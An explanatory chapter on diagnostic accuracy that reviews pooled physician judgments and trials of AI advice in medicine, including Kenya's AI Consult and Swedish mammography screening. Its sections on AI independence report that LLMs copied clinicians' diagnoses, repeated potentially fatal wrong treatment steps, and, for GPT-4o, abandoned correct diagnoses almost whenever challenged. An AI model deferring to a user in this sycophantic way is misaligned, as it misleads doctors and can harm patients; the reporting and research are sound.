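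### Pooling diagnoses

Diagnoses can't be averaged like numbers, so pooling them requires another method. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used answers from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online service where doctors and students solve teaching cases. Each person's first diagnosis got 1 point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. The researchers added up the points for each diagnosis and kept the three with the highest totals.

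For example, suppose one doctor lists pneumonia then embolism, a second lists embolism then pneumonia, and a third lists a collapsed lung then embolism. With 1 point for a first choice and half a point for a second, embolism gets 2 points, pneumonia 1.5 and a collapsed lung 1, so embolism comes top although only one doctor put it first. The method works because mistaken doctors tend to name different diseases, while those who are partly right all list the true one.

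The study covered 1,572 cases and 2,069 people. An answer counted as correct if any of its top three diagnoses matched the case author's.

- Individuals were right in 62.5% of cases.
- Pairs were right in about 75%.
- Groups of five were right in about 80%.
- Groups of nine were right in 85.6%.

More than half of the improvement came from adding one other person. Pairs of doctors from other fields also beat individual specialists in the specialists' own fields, getting 77.7% of cases right compared with 66.3%. Groups of nine still beat individuals by about 20 percentage points when only one diagnosis counted instead of three.

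Nearly 80% of the participants were trainees or students, but leaving out the students made little difference to the results for groups of nine. A larger doubt is that somebody had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and written them up clearly. If that person had left out the night sweats of the woman with tuberculosis, all nine readers might have agreed on heart failure. Barnett and colleagues also could not tell whether better answers would have changed anyone's treatment.

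In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to family doctors, again by combining individual answers in simulated groups. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) later pooled doctors' diagnoses with those of AI models in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*.

### What these procedures cost

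A rule removes noise by making everyone give the same answer, so a flaw in the rule biases every judgment made with it. Rules are also rigid. Pietarinen and Stanley argue that guidelines and checklists serve patients with rare or novel diseases badly, because the doctor first has to come up with a hypothesis that isn't in the protocol. Recht warns that decision-support systems can erode expertise and take over decisions that should be left to professionals. Rigidity and lost expertise are connected, because a doctor who rarely works without a score gets less practice at spotting patients it doesn't fit.

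Scores still depend partly on judgment. Three of the Well​s score's points depend on the doctor's opinion, and APACHE IV includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which clinicians rate how a patient's eyes, speech and movements respond. Two clinicians who rate the same drowsy patient differently will calculate different risks of death. This noise is usually smaller than in an overall judgment because each question is narrower, but a precise-looking total can make it hard to notice.

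Rules are cheap to use. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a supervised clerk applying a formula. Independent opinions are expensive because several clinicians have to study the same patient. They also take time. *Evaluation of a Health Information Technology–Enabled Collective Intelligence Platform to Improve Diagnosis* describes a planned trial in which primary care clinicians would receive the pooled views of at least five colleagues within 80 hours. That may be soon enough for a patient with months of unexplained weight loss, but it would probably be too late for someone like the Swiss patient, who fainted on the day her chest pain began.

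## Where in the decision should AI advice come?

An LLM can give an opinion on a case within seconds, without the cost of asking a second doctor. How useful that opinion is depends partly on when the doctor sees it and on what the LLM has already read. In the main trial of this question, doctors scored about equally well whether they saw the LLM's analysis before or after forming their own. But when the LLM had read a doctor's answer, it often repeated that answer, so its opinion was no longer independent. The safest arrangement is to have the LLM analyze the patient's findings before anyone tells it what the doctor thinks.

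### An LLM that outscored its users

In an early test in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use ordinary resources such as Google and had an hour for up to six vignettes. For each vignette, the doctors filled in a grid much like the one for deliberate reflection, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

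The doctors' median score for filling in the grid was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The LLM's 92% score is less impressive than it looks. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 are for listing findings that support or oppose the three diagnoses, and only 2 are for the final diagnosis. An LLM can fill in every box at length, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave some nearly empty. The researchers also refined the LLM's prompt beforehand and ran it only three times.

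Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might do better if they learned to write good prompts. A trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained 60 doctors in AI and then let half of them, chosen at random, use an LLM on similar vignettes. The LLM users scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%. Both groups had the training, so the result does not show that it worked. The doctors without an LLM also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement.

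Even after 20 hours of training, the doctors using the LLM scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone. But LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial, reports that doctors did better than the LLM in 31% of cases. These cases involved warning signs and context that the LLM seems to have missed. A hospital that simply followed the LLM would do worse in those cases.

### Five places for the advice

The table sets out five ways to combine a clinician's judgment with an AI tool's.

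| Placement | What it could reduce | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives its view first | Premature closure and availability bias, by adding diagnoses early; pattern noise, if every doctor starts from the same list | Doctors anchor on the AI, so its mistakes become a bias they all share |
| The AI gives its view after the clinician has committed | Premature closure; occasion noise from a tired or hurried first answer | The clinician clings to the first answer or gives it up too easily; the AI copies the clinician |
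| The AI critiques the clinician's reasoning | Confirmation bias and overconfidence | The critique starts from the clinician's idea and may be too agreeable |
| The AI watches in the background and speaks only on a problem | Oversights, which are a source of occasion noise | False alarms cause alert fatigue, and silence can be falsely reassuring |
| Software pools the AI's answer with human opinions | Level, pattern and occasion noise | Pooling keeps any bias that people and the AI share |

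### The 2026 trial

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed how doctors and the AI worked together. They tested 70 doctors, almost all in internal medicine, using the vignettes and scoring grid from Goh's trial. The AI was still a version of GPT-4, but it had detailed instructions to analyse the case itself, then set its diagnoses beside the doctor's in a table that showed where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it.

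In the AI-first group, doctors pasted the case into the AI tool and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, doctors answered using conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the tool, and then kept or revised their answers.

| Condition | Where the figure comes from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | First answers of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group | 75% |
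| AI second | Final answers of the same 43 doctors | 82% |
| AI first | Answers of the 27 doctors in the AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 of the AI's own analyses from the AI-first group | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

The discussion section gives a median of 89.5%, so the two figures for AI alone probably differ because one is a mean and the other a median. Either way, the doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone.

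The 75% should be read with more caution, because the trial had no separate group of doctors working without AI. The same doctors scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after, so part of the rise may come from taking a second look. Doctors who knew they could revise their answers may also have put less effort into the first ones. There is little sign of that, as doctors without AI in Goh's trial had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes.

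A rheumatology trial shows how a before-and-after comparison can exaggerate the benefit of an AI tool. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published cases, either in their usual way or with Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool cleared for medical use in Europe. Doctors in the Valmed group were right 22% of the time before they consulted the tool and 33% afterwards, while doctors in the comparison group were right 35% of the time.

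Doctors using the tool did save time, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the others. The tool also raised its users' average confidence from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy. Valmed alone was right only 33.3% of the time, so it could do little to improve their accuracy. The doctors may also have accepted its answers too quickly. In an earlier trial involving some of the same researchers, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with an LLM were more accurate than both students without one and the LLM alone. Students with the LLM took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those without it. The tools and participants differed between the trials, so we can't be sure that the extra time explains the different results.

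### Did it matter who went first?

The three-point gap between AI first and AI second in Everett's trial could be due to chance. The true difference could plausibly be anything from about 8 points in favour of AI first to 2 points in favour of AI second. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so its result cannot show that the order makes no difference.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group on the final diagnosis and next steps, which make up 4 of the 19 points and matter most to a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. Order was also not the only difference between the groups, because the AI-second group saw the comparison table automatically and the AI-first group saw it only if they chose to.

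Showing the AI's advice first might lead to higher scores in this trial because the AI outscored the doctors on these six vignettes. Anything that pulled doctors towards its answers, including anchoring, would tend to raise their scores. The same pull would lower their scores on cases that the AI gets wrong. A hospital can't tell from the average score whether its doctors are learning from the AI or copying it.

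After doctors in the AI-second group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Both arrangements helped mainly by removing very low scores. We would expect this if AI reduced noise, though Everett and colleagues did not measure noise directly.

They credit the improvement over Goh's trial to the new procedure, because the AI alone and the doctors alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but fewer doctors in the second trial had never used an LLM (9%, compared with 16% in the first). A facilitator also showed everyone in the second trial how to paste in the whole case, which may have helped as much as the critiques did.

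### How a second opinion lost its independence

The instructions told the AI to complete its own analysis before considering anything the doctor had written. During the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the AI did not seem to be doing this, so the researchers sampled 58 of its analyses, 29 from each group, covering two of the vignettes. They compared each one with the first answers of a doctor in the AI-second group. Doctors had named three diagnoses and the AI had named five.

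The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the doctor's answers, and in 3% when the AI had answered first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

The 3% is how often the AI and a doctor would reach such similar lists independently, so most of the extra agreement must have come from the AI reading the doctor's list. The sample was small, but the gap, 14 cases compared with 1, is too large to be due to chance.

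This is the trial's most important finding for decision hygiene. A second opinion reduces noise only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first, and it is a useful check only if it can disagree. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right in 60 of 100 cases. The invented figures below illustrate what happens if the AI has read the doctor's answer.

| | AI has not seen the answer | AI has seen the answer |
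|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the doctor is right | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Agrees when the doctor is wrong | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Chance that the doctor is right, if the AI agrees | 92% | 74% |
| Doctor's errors that the AI disputes | 36 | 20 |

The AI agrees with the doctor more often in the second column, in 77 cases instead of 52, but its agreement is much weaker evidence. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will become overconfident. The arrangement also preserves pattern noise. If one doctor suspects pneumonia and another suspects an embolism in the same patient, an AI that copies the doctor's opinion will support both diagnoses.

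### What happens to the AI's accuracy

Copying the doctor's opinion does no harm if the doctor is right, so it matters how much a wrong opinion misleads the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 difficult published cases. Each model analysed each case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, which sometimes left out the right diagnosis.

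When the list included the right diagnosis, the AI was on average 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it too, though some of that gain is just copying. When the list left it out, the AI was on average 5.4 points less likely to include it. This drop varied widely between models, from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to one too small to distinguish from zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Everett's trial used a model from the GPT-4 family, so newer models may copy less, but most of the 21 versions still did significantly worse when the list left out the right diagnosis.

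The models also repeated wrong treatment plans. Doctors had rated the potential harm of each misguided next step. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs per case, and the version of Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's input recovered the lost diagnoses in three models without losing the benefit of good input. They also ran the AI 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which averages out the AI's own noise. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, averaged over all the models, and kept 73.1% of the helpful ones.

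The simplest remedy is for doctors to ask the AI for its analysis before entering their own view, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that tend to agree with the user. Six doctors in Everett's AI-second group did not always follow the instructions, and some of them pasted in the case without their answers, which probably got them a more independent opinion. This remedy is harder to apply on a ward, where an AI that reads the medical record also reads what earlier doctors thought, which for the woman with tuberculosis would have begun with heart failure.

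### Does committing first protect the doctor?

Even if the AI is kept independent of the doctor, there is still the question of when the doctor should see its answer. The general case for sequencing favours recording your own opinion first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, supports this but warns that people may also become attached to their first answer.

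Doctors sometimes stick with a wrong answer even when an LLM shows them the right one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with an LLM. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the LLM's was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64% of the time.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may not keep a doctor independent either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had doctors diagnose 82 rare hormone disorders with an AI called PULSE. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed the AI's answer. Six other doctors, three of them less experienced, saw the AI's answer alongside the case. Accuracy was similar, at roughly 45% to 62% in both groups. But the final answers of the doctors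 who diagnosed first followed the AI's more closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others.

If doctors were anchoring on the AI, we would expect the opposite. One explanation is that doctors who see a different answer after finishing a case only have to decide whether to switch, while those who see the AI's suggestions early may treat them as one finding among many. However, the study had only eleven doctors, so the difference may reflect their personal habits.

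Larger reviews do not settle when AI advice should come. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies and found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on doctors working with LLMs as preliminary and highly uncertain.

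Patients seem to prefer that doctors make an independent assessment before looking at an AI's output. In one experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor did this.

### Advice during the consultation

In most of these studies, someone had already taken the patient's history. AI that gives advice while the doctor is still taking the history could also reduce confirmation bias by suggesting questions that test other diagnoses.

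*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a test of a tool that listens to the consultation and continually displays possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The test involved 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The benefit in ordinary practice is probably smaller, because some co-authors were from the tool's maker and doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up.

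The tool also ran during the consultations without AI support, but doctors could not see its output. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time in these consultations, compared with 55.8% when the suggestion was visible, though that increase could be due to chance. Doctors therefore often made the same mistake as the AI without copying it. One likely reason is that the AI received only the answers to questions the doctor chose to ask. An AI that relies on the doctor's questioning is never fully independent, even if it is not given the doctor's diagnosis.

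### Critics and silent observers

A critique starts from the doctor's own reasoning and looks for weaknesses in it. A program called ATTENDING was already critiquing doctors' treatment plans in 1983. A good critique could provide some of the benefits of deliberate reflection and also supply knowledge the doctor lacks. Everett's trial can't show how much critiques help, because both groups had access to them. In 10% of the AI-second cases, the AI also failed to display the comparison table.

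An AI critic must keep its answer when the doctor is wrong and change it when the doctor is right. Lopez and colleagues tested this by arguing with the models about their chosen diagnosis. When GPT-4o was wrong and the researchers argued for the right diagnosis, it switched every time. But it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and they argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a right diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but they accepted a correction only 26–28% of the time.

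GPT-4o's agreement is therefore almost no evidence of who is right. The versions of GPT-5 that seldom changed their answers are more useful for a single challenge, but a doctor gains little from debating with them. Most of the other models fell between these extremes and moved towards the right answer more readily than away from it.

A background checker alerts the doctor only when it detects a problem. It could catch a drug that someone forgot to restart or an abnormal result that nobody read, without influencing the doctor's first impression. In a large trial of such a tool, clinicians made better decisions but patients' short-term outcomes did not clearly improve, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A checker usually has to read the doctor's notes, and the experiments on copying suggest that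 a confident but wrong diagnosis in those notes could make it less likely to raise an alert.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposes a different trigger for showing AI advice, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the scans it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This would reduce needless interruptions but would not help a doctor who is confident but wrong.

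### Pooling the answers

Software can also combine the doctor's and the AI's answers without either answer having to change. Zöller and colleagues did this for 2,133 vignettes, using 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors on the Human Diagnosis Project and lists from five LLMs. They scored each diagnosis as in the earlier study of pooled diagnoses (1 point for a first choice, half a point for a second), but gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases.

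Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and then embolism, while the AI lists embolism and then a collapsed lung. If both lists count equally, with 1 point for first place and 0.5 for second, embolism gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and a collapsed lung 0.5. If the AI had read the doctor's list and copied it, pneumonia would get 2 points and embolism 1, and the pooled list would match the doctor's.

One doctor combined with one LLM did better than either alone, even though four of the five LLMs beat the average doctor. Zöller and colleagues explain this by the fact that doctors and LLMs made different mistakes. When an LLM left out the right diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of cases. LLMs agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the LLMs were wrong, so asking several LLMs is not a full substitute for asking a doctor. Adding one of the two best LLMs to a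 group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

These LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and adding a doctor helped the best of them least, so the benefit may be even smaller with today's stronger models. Zöller and colleagues also regard their gains as an upper limit, because the vignettes were probably harder than most real cases. They combined the answers after collecting them, so nobody in the study had to decide what to do when a pooled list contradicted their own diagnosis.

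They suggest asking a second doctor only when the first doctor and a group of LLMs disagree, or when the first doctor is unsure. In the invented example of 100 cases, an independent AI would send 48 cases to a second doctor, including 36 of the first doctor's 40 errors. An AI that had seen the first doctor's answers would send only 23 cases, but 20 of the 40 errors would never reach the second doctor.

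## What happened when AI checks were used on real patients?

Most of the evidence on AI advice so far comes from written cases, which cannot show how the advice affects patients' health, but researchers have also tested AI tools on real patients. In Kenyan clinics, software that checks clinicians' notes led to better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans, but a randomised trial with more than 9,000 patients did not show that the patients did better. The strongest results come from breast screening, where radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers.

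These studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: better records, fewer errors as judged by reviewers, and healthier patients. One can improve without the others. If a tool reminds a clinician to write down a temperature she has already taken, the record improves but the care doesn't. If it persuades her not to prescribe an antibiotic for a child's cold, she makes one fewer error, but the child would probably have recovered either way. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes AI drafts that were better than the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. This is an improvement in records, and it helps the patient only if the next doctor would have made a mistake without the better summary.

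### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and often has no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the clinical officers' work in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

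1. The clinician types into the electronic record as usual.
2. Each time she leaves an important field (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines), the software sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o.
3. GPT-4o also receives Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad entries. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
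4. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she continues.
5. She can change her decision or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the check runs again.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. The AI tool then showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with a prompt to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect.

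Penda experimented with when to run the check. An earlier version ran only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

The timing also affects how independent the advice is. The first checks run before the clinician has entered a diagnosis, so GPT-4o has no diagnosis to copy. The later checks include the clinician's diagnosis, and in experiments by Lopez and colleagues, a wrong diagnosis misled GPT-4o more than the other models tested.

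### The 2025 study with OpenAI

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda and some for OpenAI, compared clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't, across 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They rated each visit from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers visits from March onwards, and its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

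| | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reviewers found a treatment error in about half of all visits, even with the tool. Their definition of error was broad and included missing advice for the patient as well as the wrong drug.

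Coaching probably explains part of the improvement. In the first month, clinicians had the tool but often left its red alerts unresolved, and the falls in diagnostic and treatment errors (6% and 4%) could have been due to chance. Penda then recruited colleagues to promote the tool, coached its users, and showed them how their response to red alerts ranked against their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed at 40% among the others, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. The study tested the software and coaching together, so we can't tell how much the software would have achieved alone.

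Another limitation is that the reviewers saw only the patients' notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and a fuller note can make the same decision look better justified. When GPT-4.1 rather than doctors graded the notes, the measured fall in treatment errors was larger (22%). Korom and colleagues accept that this may be because an LLM had also guided how the clinicians wrote.

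Pairs of reviewers agreed poorly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), but random disagreement between blinded reviewers is unlikely to have produced a false difference between the groups. OpenAI's role is a bigger worry because it paid for the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor measure of the quality of care, because those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%).

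Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety incidents. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, who had seen a clinician in the group without AI. The tool had recorded several red alerts but had not shown them to the clinician. The other was an infant with low oxygen, who had seen a clinician in the AI group. The tool had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alert. Korom and colleagues regard both deaths as potentially preventable. But they made that judgement knowing that the patients had died, and red alerts were so common that seeing one before a death is not surprising.

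### The 2026 randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult helps patients. The trial ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025, soon after the first study ended. It was cluster-randomised, which means that the researchers randomly chose which clinicians got the tool and put each patient in their clinician's group. They could not randomise patients individually, because clinicians could use what they learned from the tool with one patient when treating the next.

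The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

| | With AI | Without AI |
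|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the odds of treatment failure (the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one) were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The trial therefore did not show a benefit. Independent reviewers did not blame the tool for any death or hospital admission, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

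### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

In the raw figures, the AI group instead had slightly more treatment failures (odds ratio 1.08). The most likely explanation is that the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%, respectively. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure regardless of who treated them, the AI group started at a disadvantage.

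An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 21 of 1,500 (1.4%) |
| Both clinics | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 41 of 2,000 (2.1%) |

AI reduces failures at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to the riskier clinic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic removes the problem because it compares patients within the same clinic.

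The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What the trial could detect

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and it could not reliably detect a much smaller reduction. If the clinics repeated the trial without AI, chance alone could easily move the count of 94 failures up or down by about 20.

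By the researchers' method, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect a 23% reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000, presumably because he had a smaller effect or a rarer outcome in mind.

AI was always unlikely to halve treatment failures. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI made diagnostic errors in about 5.5 fewer visits per 100. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, preventing them would cut failures by about 3 per 1,000 patients, from 20 to 17. The trial's result is consistent with that, since its plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many conditions in primary care improve by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

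The comparison group's care was also better than usual. Penda audits its clinicians regularly and had offered them the earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already learned from it. The benefit might be larger at clinics with less support.

### Better ratings, ignored alerts

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the AI group did better on every measure. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note. If 70% of diagnoses would have earned a good rating without the tool, about 80% would have earned one with it.

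Specific treatment decisions did not clearly improve. Among patients with a high fever, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with AI and 46% without. The trial also found no clear difference in how clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure and malnutrition. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. But the contrast suggests that some of the improvement was in how clinicians recorded their decisions rather than in the decisions themselves. The tool may still pay for itself, because spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, while GPT-4o cost 4 cents.

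The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% safe and appropriate, either definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%). It judged 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, which limited how much the tool could help patients. The review covered only cases in which the tool raised an alert, so it did not measure how many serious problems the tool missed.

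Agweyu and colleagues also checked whether the tool's effect depended on the time of day, which could have shown whether it helps tired clinicians more. They found no sign of a difference, but only 356 of the 9,347 patients came at night. At a failure rate of 2%, that means about seven failures across both groups, far too few for a useful comparison. Time of day is also a crude measure of fatigue.

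### The Swedish mammography trial

AI has a better record in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or reading with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

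| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise their number by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, since an increase of up to 18% remains plausible. The apparent fall of 12% could be due to chance. Earlier analyses of the trial, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), found that AI raised the detection rate to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

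The rise in sensitivity does not prove that women are healthier. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) with AI. If AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

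Even so, this is much firmer evidence of fewer errors than the Kenyan studies provide, because radiologists' readings can be checked. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer, and interval cancers reveal many of the cases that radiologists missed. When a child with a fever recovers, often nobody learns whether the diagnosis was right, so researchers must rely on reviewers who disagree with each other.

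A mammogram also contains the evidence the AI needs, and the question is the same for every woman, so the AI can assess the image without relying on a clinician's questions or notes. In a consultation, the patient's problem could be almost anything, and the clinician decides what information the tool receives. The Swedish AI also changed the work directly by assigning one or two readers to each mammogram, whereas a Penda clinician could acknowledge an alert and carry on.

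The Swedish trial was more conclusive than the Kenyan one, even though interval cancers were less than a tenth as common as treatment failures in Kenya. The Swedish trial had 11 times as many participants, and its outcome depends much less on opinion.

Spotting growths during a colonoscopy is another narrow image task. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients that tested AI that highlights possible growths during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the AI's help, compared with 40.4% without it. The trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

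### Emergency departments and hospital wards

LLM tools in emergency departments have yet to show a clear benefit. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) covers Shaked, a tool that suggests diagnoses and treatments at a hospital in Haifa. According to *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), the study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two similar units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but patients stayed for 4.9 hours in both units. Waits for specialist consultations were about nine minutes shorter with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

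Shaked's developers said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). The comparison between the two units is better evidence than the developers' own figures, and it does not support savings that large.

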